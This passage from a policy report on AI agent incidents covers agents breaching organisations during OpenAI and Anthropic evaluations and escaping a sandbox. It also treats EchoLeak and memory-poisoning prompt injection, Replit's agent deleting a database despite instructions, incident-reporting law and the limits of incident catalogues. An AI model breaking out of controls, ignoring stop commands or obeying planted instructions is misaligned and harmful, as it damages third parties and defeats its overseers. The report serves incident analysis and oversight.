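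The case also complicates Pirch and colleagues' advice to rely on controls around the model, because OpenAI had such controls and they failed. Their failure doesn't justify doing without them, but a sandbox that holds one model may not hold a more capable one. The lesson may not apply to a firm with an ordinary mail agent, because these models were exceptionally good at breaking into computers and OpenAI had deliberately relaxed their safeguards.

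Outsiders have checked only part of this history. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report is therefore good evidence on the scale of the attack, but it does not cover the warnings in May or the last days before the alert, for which readers depend on OpenAI's account. That account is more believable because it includes facts that reflect badly on the company, but it may still be incomplete.

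While investigating a larger incident, OpenAI also found that agents had entered a few accounts during other evaluations. These incidents were far less serious. Similar ones may go undiscovered where nobody has a reason to review past activity.

### Anthropic's evaluations and the Medicare portal

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had broken into three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one for internal use, and that harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These breaches also happened during testing. The evaluations went back to April, so the earliest breach was not made public for at least three months.

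Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. Misconfiguration is a more ordinary fault than a sandbox failure and probably easier to prevent, since a second person can check a test's settings before it starts. It is also more worrying for companies with less expertise, because any organisation that tests agents can get a setting wrong.

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent run by its own developer, not by a customer, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the access on 10 September, 84 days later.

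Those two dates don't show how long the developer took to notice the access and how much of the 84 days then passed before it told the government. The difference matters for judging the developer, because better monitoring can address slow detection, but slow notification calls for a different decision by managers. Either way, until the government knew about the access, it could not check what the agent had reached or warn anyone whose records might be involved.

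### Who noticed, and how long it took

The six cases differ in the start and end points used to measure how long an incident took to become known.

| Case | Where it arose | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Researchers' study of a customer product | About 5 months from the report to Microsoft until publication |
| Replit | Customer use | Days from the deletion to the company's public response |
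| Email package | Customer use | Under 2 weeks from the harmful release to publication |
| Hugging Face | Developer's testing and training | 5 days from the first access to its servers until the victim's disclosure, 10 until OpenAI's |
| Anthropic | Developer's testing | 3 to 4 months from the earliest evaluation involved until disclosure |
| Medicare | Developer's own agent | 84 days from access until the government knew |

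A longer delay before disclosure is not always worse. Aim kept quiet about EchoLeak so that attackers would not learn of the flaw before Microsoft fixed it, and no one is known to have been harmed by the wait. Delay in telling the victim of an intrusion has no such benefit, because the victim is the one who can change the passwords. The interval for EchoLeak is counted from the report to Microsoft, and the flaw may have existed for some time before that.

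In four of the six cases, someone other than the company responsible for the agent or tool noticed first: outside researchers for EchoLeak, the customer (Lemkin) for Replit, a security company for the email package and the victim in the Hugging Face case. Replit is the least clear of the four because Lemkin, as the agent's user, was better placed to notice than the company that supplied it. Who noticed first in the Anthropic and Medicare cases is unclear from the dates alone.

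Outsiders discovered two-thirds of the documented incidents, but their share of all agent incidents may be much smaller. In EMA's survey, only about 4% of organisations first learned of trouble from a customer or outside partner. Both figures can be right because outsiders are much more likely to publish. A researcher gains a reputation by publishing, a security company gains customers, and a victim may have to warn its own users, while an operator who catches an agent's mistake can repair the damage without disclosing it. Suppose operators are first to notice 900 of 1,000 incidents and publish 1% of them, while outsiders notice the other 100 and publish 30%. The public would hear of 39 incidents, 30 of them found by outsiders.

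Because of the same selection, the number of published cases can't establish how common such events are, and catalogues of incidents have the same limitation. A single case can still prove that a particular kind of failure is possible. One deleted database shows that an agent can ignore a written instruction not to make changes, and one stolen mailbox would show that an update can make a trusted tool harmful.

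The cases also show that people can notice an agent without being able to stop it. Aim knew that Copilot belonged to Microsoft, and Koi could report the email package to npm. Hugging Face, however, contained the intrusion on its own servers but could not tell for several days whose agents had caused it, so it could not ask their operator to shut them down.

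## What must be reported, to whom, and what a useful report contains

A company whose agent breaks into another organisation, or sends the company's files to a stranger, may have to tell an authority, the people affected or its investors. This depends mainly on how much harm followed, what kind of data leaked and whether the company develops AI or only uses it. None of the main rules depends on whether an agent was involved, so a company can comply with all of them without recording the agent's involvement.

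### Laws written for AI

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents. The provider is the organisation that puts the system on the market, while a deployer is one that uses it. A system is high-risk if it has a purpose listed in the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the duty to report depends on harm, not on whether the system was compromised, so a flaw like EchoLeak falls outside the duty unless it leads to one of these consequences.

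Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Those requirements are in Chapter III, which also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much Article 73 can require in the meantime. The duty to keep logs is in the same chapter, so even a provider that had to report an incident this autumn might have no duty under the Act to keep the records that would explain it.

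Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55. Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how they can meet it. They send these reports to the EU's AI Office, which also receives Article 73 reports from companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model.

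In the US, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), most of its reporting triggers also require harm to have occurred. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which counts even without such harm. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Neither law applies to a firm that only uses an agent.

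Australia may go further by requiring AI companies to report incidents with rogue agents to the affected organisation and to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, according to an ABC News report cited in ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). The government hopes to introduce legislation before the end of the year. The plan follows the access to the Medicare portal. OpenAI has apologised for the access and for its delay in notifying the government.

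### Rules that apply with or without an agent

General rules on data protection and cybersecurity cover many more organisations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial firms in the EU. Its numerical thresholds for incidents include more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours and a cost above €100,000. The EU's NIS2 Directive may also require organisations in sectors such as energy and health to warn a national authority within 24 hours of a significant incident.

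| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | First deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident, defined by harm | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No |
| General-purpose AI code, Commitment 9 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Model provider | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type | No |
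| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Only in anonymised yearly summaries |
| GDPR, as adopted in 2016 | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Organisation responsible for the data | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours | Not usually |
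| DORA | Major incident, judged by several thresholds | Financial firm | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing it as major | Not usually |
| US securities rules on risk factors | A risk that matters to investors, whether or not an incident has happened | Company registered with the securities regulator | Investors, through filings | Next annual or quarterly filing | Yes |

### A stolen file at an ordinary firm

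Suppose the office manager works for a furniture maker with 200 employees in the Netherlands, and a planted email has made her agent send the salary list to a stranger.

The AI Act would not require a report. Leaking personal data arguably infringes a right that EU law protects, so the leak might meet the definition of a serious incident. But an office mail agent is not normally a high-risk system, and even if it were, the duty to report would fall on the agent's provider. The model's developer might have a separate duty to report if it learned of a sufficiently serious case, but the furniture maker doesn't have to tell the developer.

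The GDPR applies because names and salaries are personal data. The firm must notify the Dutch data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk, which is hard to argue when a thief has the file. If the risk is high, the firm must also tell the employees. The notice to the authority must describe the nature of the breach, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and the firm's response. The firm could accurately write "A salary file was emailed to an unauthorised recipient" without revealing that an agent sent it. The firm may not know that an agent was involved, since the mail server recorded an ordinary message from the manager's account.

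If the agent had sent the firm's supplier prices instead, the file might have contained no personal data. In that case, none of the rules in the table would have required this firm to report the theft, even though the attack would have been the same and the loss possibly larger. In the US, the firm might not have to report even the theft of the salary list, because state breach laws typically cover names only in combination with identifiers such as Social Security or bank account numbers.

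The gap grows when one attacker steals from many firms, for example by using the same email to take a price list from each of 1,000 companies. Gomez and colleagues note that SB 53 doesn't provide for adding up related incidents, and that the AI Act mentions harm spreading at scale but provides no way to detect the pattern. DORA makes financial firms group incidents that share a cause. But each firm can group only the incidents it knows about, so somebody would have to collect reports from all 1,000 companies to recognise a single campaign.

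Gomez and colleagues wrote criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention and applied them to ten incidents. One was a platform for agents that had left its database exposed. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, although an attacker could have caused harm rated 4 or 5, and the incident met only a separate criterion for near misses. Because the team also chose the incidents, the exercise is better evidence of gaps in existing laws than of how well their criteria would work.

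### What companies tell investors

Filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are the only public record in the table. Registered companies must describe their material risks (those a reasonable investor would probably consider important) and can be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings had warned of AI incidents. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public catalogues and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used language models to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

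In 950 of these cases (50%), the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The company had mentioned the risk beforehand in 852 cases (45%) and added it only afterwards in 99 (5%). Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%). The matching was generous, because a general warning about a company's AI could count as disclosure of a specific failure. With much broader categories, 42% of incidents still had no matching disclosure.

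Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A compromised agent would usually count as a system failure. The share of all incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

More warnings do not necessarily give investors more information. Meta's annual report of January 2026 lists "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" as something that might happen. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta added this risk without acknowledging that it had already happened. Companies' cybersecurity warnings were once associated with later breaches, but that association weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings whatever their exposure.

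The study covers AI incidents in general, and its sample leaves out much of the activity that matters for agents. OpenAI and Anthropic are absent because they were not SEC registrants. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they supplied the AI system, but in 24% of those where they only deployed it, as most firms that use agents do. The catalogues also rely on media coverage, so the data could not include incidents that companies kept secret.

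### Finding the cause

A notice that satisfies the law may do little to help prevent the next incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* traces an incident back through a chain of causes, which it sorts into three groups. System factors, which are present before the agent receives a task, include the training data, the feedback and methods used in training, the standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the ordinary code around the model). Contextual factors are the task itself, the tools available and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes closest to the harm, which the paper divides into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. These labels describe faults in an agent's behaviour and don't imply that it thinks as a person does.

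In the theft of the salary list, a system factor would be scaffolding that passed the email to the model without marking it as untrusted. The planted paragraph and the agent's needless access to the salary folder would be contextual factors. The cognitive error is harder to identify. The model may have treated the paragraph as part of the manager's request, or recognised it as a stranger's instruction and followed it anyway. Labelling outside text more clearly might prevent the first error but not the second.

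To tell them apart, an investigator needs the full text the model received and generated, including any written reasoning. That reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

The paper applies the method to EchoLeak. Public advisories showed that Copilot's safeguards had missed both the malicious email and the outgoing data, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden commands or had recognised and obeyed them. Investigators would need the email as Copilot processed it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and a record of what Microsoft changed. Without these, outsiders cannot judge how much risk remained after the fix.

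Much of this material is too sensitive to circulate, so the paper separates what belongs in a report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report would include the exact model and system version, the settings needed to rerun the system, the tools and their versions, and redacted extracts from the logs. The company would keep the complete logs, the documentation and a history of changes. In severe cases, investigators might also need access to the model.

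### What a security report adds

Pustozerova and colleagues build on this by adding records for investigating attacks. They want reports to cover delegation, trust boundaries, messages between agents, and reads and writes to memory, which can help identify tampering. They also separate what an agent could do from what it did. For example, an agent may have twenty tools and use two, or its design may require approval for a step that its user has set to run automatically.

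The table applies their main elements to a delayed version of the theft, in which an email plants a note in the agent's memory in March and the agent sends out the salary list in July.

| Record | What it might show |
|---|---|
| Runtime trace: messages, reasoning text and tool calls | In July the agent retrieved a note, opened the salary list and sent it |
| Memory reads and writes | The agent had saved the note in March |
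| Data provenance | The note came from an outside email, not from the manager |
| Designed and actual autonomy | The agent should have asked before sending attachments, but the manager had turned this off |
| Available and used tools | The agent could also delete files, but only searched and sent |
| Identity and access tokens | Every call used the manager's account |
| Delegation chain | The manager's request started the task, and no other agent passed it on |
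| Trust boundaries | The design treated saved notes as trustworthy |

An investigator with only the July trace would see an agent act on its own notes and might conclude that the model had made a mistake. To recognize the attack, the investigator would also need the March entry and its source.

Both papers are proposals, and neither tested whether investigators find causes more often when they have these records. Pustozerova and colleagues also leave open which elements should be compulsory. That choice matters because a small firm could probably supply the tool calls and the account used, but might struggle to document every trust boundary in a product it bought.

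### How long to keep the logs

Once they apply, the AI Act's logging rules will require logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the rules don't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and that six months may be too short for a compromise that builds up slowly. If the note in the example had stayed inactive until October, the firm could lawfully have deleted the record of the March email.

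Developers may keep less data. When *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* appeared in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have no data stored. A firm that relied on its model's developer to keep the evidence could find that there was none. The paper recommends that companies set a default retention period, extend it when an investigation requires it, and keep data longer from the start for agents that handle purchases or financial decisions.

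A further rule for agents with memory could be to keep the source of a saved note for as long as the agent keeps the note. This would preserve the March email in the example without storing every routine message for years.

### Objections to detailed reports

The first objection is cost, but storage is a small part of it for agents that work with text. Suppose an agent performs 100 tasks a day, each with 30 calls to the model, and the firm saves a 50,000-token context at every call. At about four bytes per token, six months of logs would take up roughly 110 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive drive. Screen recordings from browser agents would take up far more space. Staff time to organise the logs, protect them and work out what happened will probably cost more than storage.

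Privacy is a more serious difficulty. If the agent opened the salary list, a complete log contains a second copy of it, and anyone who stole the log could read the salaries without having to trick the agent. The GDPR also requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold, which conflicts with saving everything in case it proves useful. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, such as their scaffolding and standing instructions. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing these secrets can lead to under-reporting, and cite the lack of verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as an example.

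Attackers could also exploit the reporting system. Someone might attack a company mainly to make it file a report that discloses its secrets, or design an attack that the report's required fields don't capture. A compromised agent might alter its own logs. Even published totals can reveal information about individual reports. If a regulator published a category's total only once it had ten reports, a competitor could file nine false ones and learn from the publication that somebody had filed a real one.

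Agents that process reports are another target. A report that quoted the hotel email in full would include the planted paragraph, and an agent summarising reports for the regulator would then read it.

Pustozerova and colleagues treat these as open research problems but suggest some protections. Companies could store logs in a form that reveals tampering, and disclose different amounts of information to the public, researchers and courts. Standard reports could replace narrative with fixed categories, like those in VERIS, the classification scheme behind Verizon's breach reports. Categories protect privacy only if each is broad enough to contain many incidents. They can also leave out important details. VERIS, for example, has no action category that clearly fits an attacker who deceives a model.

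### The aviation model

European aviation law, under Regulation 376/2014, combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with compulsory de-identification and a "just culture" that protects people who report honest mistakes, but not gross negligence. It is a counterexample to the common argument against compulsory reports, that people will hide their mistakes if admitting them brings punishment. International rules also require investigation of near misses without assigning blame, according to Gomez and colleagues. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that a similar approach could support reporting under Article 73.

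The aviation rules show that a duty to report and protection for the reporter can coexist, but they fit the largest AI developers less well. A pilot who reports an error is usually an employee, while a company that reports a break-in by its agent may be sued by the victims. Removing the company's name may not hide its identity, because few companies could have 1,200 agents running in a single test. De-identification would work much better for the furniture maker, which may be one of thousands of firms using the same mail agent. The report would still have to name the product and version for others to learn from it, so readers could identify the product's maker.

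### Voluntary schemes

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which proposals often combine. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, aimed at learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. The slides don't require anyone to do either.

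The standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on the OECD's common reporting framework, which could become the basis of an international standard. But the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* warns that the framework lacks information needed to handle cybersecurity issues, which could stop security teams from adopting it.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) aimed at agents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft plan on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote it. SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and publish advice. The announcement cites NASA's voluntary, confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of how an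 industry can learn from its failures.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the details of the draft. Members would report when an AI system enters a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would have to:

- notify affected organisations as soon as possible;
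- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate;
- describe their repairs within 90 days.

They would also preserve prompts, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials, which overlap considerably with the records Pustozerova and colleagues want. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a mistaken belief that a target was simulated would not remove the duty to report.

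These triggers depend on compromise, so they would cover cases that the laws miss. If the furniture maker were a member, it would have to report the theft of its supplier prices as well as its salary list. Reports of near misses may be even more valuable. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other firms with similar systems could learn from it. He adds that such behaviour often involves no flaw that can be catalogued or patched, so the usual system for disclosing vulnerabilities does not cover it.

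Axios reports that the draft offers no formal safe harbour to companies that disclose damaging details, whereas reporting in aviation is supported by legal protection. Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, said there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That is encouraging, but companies may become more reluctant once they have their own incident to report and their lawyers have reviewed the draft.

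The other weakness is that some major developers are not members. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), the alliance had more than 100 members in October and hundreds more companies were waiting for approval, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined. SAFE would therefore receive reports from the two developers whose agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 only if they joined or chose to contribute. Hugging Face, which suffered one of those break-ins, helped write the draft.

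## What incident catalogues record and why they give no incident rate

SAFE is still a proposal and regulators keep most of the reports they receive confidential, so anyone counting agent incidents has to use public catalogues. These help people find out what has gone wrong and how, but they can't show how often, because the number of entries depends on what people notice, publish and record as well as on what agents do.

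### Three catalogues

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of harm from every kind of AI, including robotaxi collisions and deepfake scams. People submit sources, and editors decide what each one documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They attach every source about an event to a single incident ID, so a lawsuit two years later doesn't become a second incident. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a colleague happened to stop a mail agent from sending out a salary list, the event could qualify, but it usually wouldn't if the agent's own filter blocked the message.

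The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor compiles its entries with software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The monitor adds new articles to an entry for four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so the monitor can count a story twice if it returns to the news. The OECD does not verify what the articles claim. Its description of the method gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor finds each day, about 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another.

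The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which Kumar and colleagues built, is the only one of the three designed for agents.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public documents, mostly submitted one by one | News articles | 17 kinds of public source, including vulnerability notices and court records |
| Counting unit | One harmful or nearly harmful event | One cluster of news articles | One event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability |
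| Main coding | Developer, deployer, harmed party, system | Type and severity of harm, people affected, country | Who acted, what started the event, autonomy, outcome |
| Who codes | Editors | Language models | One curator, then a second reviewer |
| Size | IDs up to 1,618 in the batch ending July 2026 | About 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | 487 records on 5 September 2026 |

How EchoLeak is classified depends on each catalogue's rules. Under the AIID's guide, it would normally be an "issue", because it has no documented victim. Under the OECD's definitions, it is a hazard. AIR gives it a full record and marks the harm as demonstrated, not realised.

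The totals therefore can't be compared directly. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates, including those that matched incidents in the AIID or AIAAIC, another hand-curated catalogue. They attributed 6,129 incidents to the monitor, a little over a third of the roughly 17,000 entries the OECD listed that month.

### What makes a catalogue grow

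The AIID added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026, 37% more than the 108 it added in the three months to January (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup* for the earlier period, 2026). This does not show that harm rose by 37%, because some of the new entries describe older events. Reports about an election in Kosovo led Atherton to look for older cases there that the international press had missed (*AI Incident Roundup* for the later period, 2026), and at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Others describe events from years earlier, including a scam with an incident date in 2020.

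Only 11 of the 148 entries in the batch are in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. One concerns an OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite commands to stop. In at least three others, people used AI to attack someone else or build phishing sites, so the 11 aren't a count of agents that failed or were compromised. Several agent cases from late July reached the editors too late to be included.

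The OECD monitor grows with press coverage. The OECD notes that incidents have recently received more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news. That share has a denominator, but it measures what journalists write about. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' profits, the share would fall even if agents did as much damage as before. The OECD's paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* therefore treats changes in the data as changes in coverage. The way the monitor sorts entries also seems to have changed. Explanations attached to entries in 2026 mention categories such as "beneficial use" (OECD), which are not in the description of the method, so part of any difference between years may come from new rules.

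### What AIR contains

Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidates in their 17 kinds of source. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, covering events that became public from 2022 onwards. Each record includes a supporting quotation from a source that they could open. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source.

Every record has one label for how the event became public and another for whether a real party suffered a consequence.

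| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an actual attack or attempt | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure: no attacker triggered the event | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure: somebody reported a flaw in a product | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All records | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The 38% mostly reflects how many records of each kind the catalogue contains. If researchers had reported twice as many product flaws, and 1% of the additional flaws had also caused harm, AIR would have 186 cases of realised harm among 686 records, or 27%. The share would be 11 percentage points lower even though agents had caused slightly more harm.

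The five exceptions in the lower rows show why AIR codes the outcome separately from how an event became public. In one research demonstration, for example, researcher-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

The share of harmful cases also depends on which records are counted. Of the 184 harmful cases, 43 involve physical machines that don't use generative AI. In others, a person acted on an AI system's output, or an attacker targeted the system without making it act. Kumar and colleagues therefore concentrate on 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. A single security-research website, Embrace the Red, lowers that share because it was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that site the share rises to 31%, and without the ten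 largest sources it rises to 40%.

AIR also counts events equally, whatever their size. A malicious email package would be one record whether it copied mail from one firm or 300. The sources for 390 of the 487 records include no information on how any safeguard performed, so the catalogue can't show which safeguards work.

Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they disclose that this conflict of interest could have affected how they collected and labelled cases. One person made or settled the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so nobody knows how often two people working independently would agree. A planned correction process independent of the employer was not operating when they froze the data. Kumar and colleagues warn against presenting the catalogue's 24% or 38% as the chance that an agent does harm.

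They propose a more modest use, checking what security tests leave out, which requires knowing only that a failure has happened. The 92 safety failures, for example, have no counterpart in InjecAgent.

### Why harm appears to rise with autonomy

Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. Most of this rise disappears when the records are separated by how they became public, so it is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous. In the table, "field records" are in-the-wild events and safety failures, and "research records" are responsible disclosures and demonstrations.

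| Autonomy | Realised harm, all records | Realised harm, field records | Realised harm, research records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Acts after approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most field records involve harm and almost no research records do. The overall share of records involving harm rises with autonomy mainly because 92% of the records on assistants come from research, compared with 44% for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy in the full catalogue the same mix of record types, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. The steep rise disappears, although the small numbers of records make these adjusted figures unreliable.

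The coding may also contribute, because the autonomy label depends partly on what happened in the incident. AIR records the highest level of independence that a system showed during the event, regardless of what the product can do. Replit's agent is coded as semi-autonomous because it ran several commands without approval while working on a task Lemkin had given it. EchoLeak is in the assistant group because Copilot retrieved the email while answering an employee.

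Agents with more autonomy may well cause more harm, since nobody has to approve what they do. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many agents at each level of autonomy ran without incident, and to compare agents doing similar work. AIR doesn't have the data for either step.

### A survey that became a catalogue entry

A catalogue can also contain an entry that doesn't describe a particular incident. In April 2026, the OECD monitor added an entry titled *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents*. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.) The entry's machine-written summary refers to a 2026 report and gives the share of organisations that experienced "API-related breaches" as 32%.

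The report is very probably Salt Security's survey of 327 security professionals. Salt's press release from the same month, *As AI Agents Outpace Security, Most Organizations Face an Unsecured API Surge* (2026), gives the same 32%, but as the share of organisations that had an API security incident, a broader term than breach. The figure does not link those incidents to agents. The "surge" in the title refers to the number of APIs. An earlier Salt survey found incidents at 33% of organisations, according to BetaNews' *Poor API security practices could put agentic AI deployments at risk*, so the two surveys show no sign of a surge in the share affected.

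The monitor classified the entry as a hazard because the article described no specific event that had caused harm, so a user who counts only incidents would leave it out. But the entry still counts toward the total of about 17,000, and anyone searching for agents will find its headline about a surge in incidents. Under the AIID's guide, editors would normally exclude such a claim because they couldn't identify the events behind it.

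The monitor lists other research in the same way, such as a September 2026 entry about agents that developed their own shorthand in simulated environments. People may therefore cite a survey and a catalogue as two independent sources even though the catalogue includes the survey. Pustozerova and colleagues, for example, use a chart that includes the monitor's totals to support their statement that attackers increasingly target agents. Growing press coverage of surveys could change that chart, although a single entry would barely affect it.

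### From an incident to a record

Removing every doubtful entry would still leave the larger problem of incidents that never reach a catalogue. Suppose an agent sends the salary list to a stranger. Somebody must first notice that the file has gone. An investigator must then work out that the agent sent it, the firm or an outsider must make the case public, and an editor or a program must find the report and accept it. The expected number of genuine records is therefore:

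*records = exposure × true incident rate × P(detected) × P(attributed to an agent) × P(disclosed) × P(catalogued)*

Exposure could be measured in agent-years (one agent running for one year). Each probability applies only to incidents that have passed the previous stage. The invented figures below show how very different incident rates can produce the same catalogue.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
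| Exposure, in agent-years | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True incidents per agent-year | 0.01 | 1 |
| Incidents that happen | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Detected | 50% | 10% |
| Attributed to an agent | 50% | 10% |
| Disclosed | 10% | 5% |
| Catalogued | 40% | 20% |
| Records | 100 | 100 |

An agent has an incident about once a century in case A and about once a year in case B. A researcher with only the 100 records could not tell which case was true.

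A rise in recorded incidents is just as hard to interpret. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported AI harms double, systems may be failing more often, deployment may have doubled, or detection or reporting may have improved. These explanations call for different policies. A regulator might restrict agents if they were failing more often, but restricting them when only reporting had improved would punish firms for being more open.

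There is little evidence for estimating the four probabilities. Salt Security found that 64.5% of organisations would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what an agent had done the day before. This suggests that problems with detection and attribution keep many investigations from tracing an incident to the agent, but it doesn't show how many. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, companies had reported 1.7% of the incidents themselves, but this figure can't be used to estimate the probability of disclosure because every incident in the study was already public.

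The overlap between catalogues doesn't give a reliable estimate of unrecorded incidents either. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking 100, releasing them and catching another 100. If ten of the second catch have marks, the lake holds about 1,000 fish. A researcher could treat two incident catalogues as two catches and use the duplicates to estimate how many incidents both had missed. But the method assumes that the catches are independent and that every fish is equally easy to catch. A famous incident such as the Replit database deletion is likely to appear in every catalogue, while one that a firm keeps secret can appear in none. The estimate would therefore probably be too low. Kumar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the duplicates they merged, because their sources overlap and are not random samples.

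The probabilities also vary between kinds of harm. A deleted database stops people from working, so somebody notices, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. Catalogues will therefore tend to under-represent theft relative to visible damage. Atherton and McGregor also expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harm inside private organisations, where many agents run.

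### Which denominator to use

Even a complete list of incidents would give no rate without a measure of exposure. Santoro calls this the denominator problem and says autonomous vehicles are the one area of AI where it largely doesn't arise. Companies must report crashes, and regulators can learn how far the vehicles have driven, so they can calculate crashes per million miles. Aviation has a similar measure, and the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

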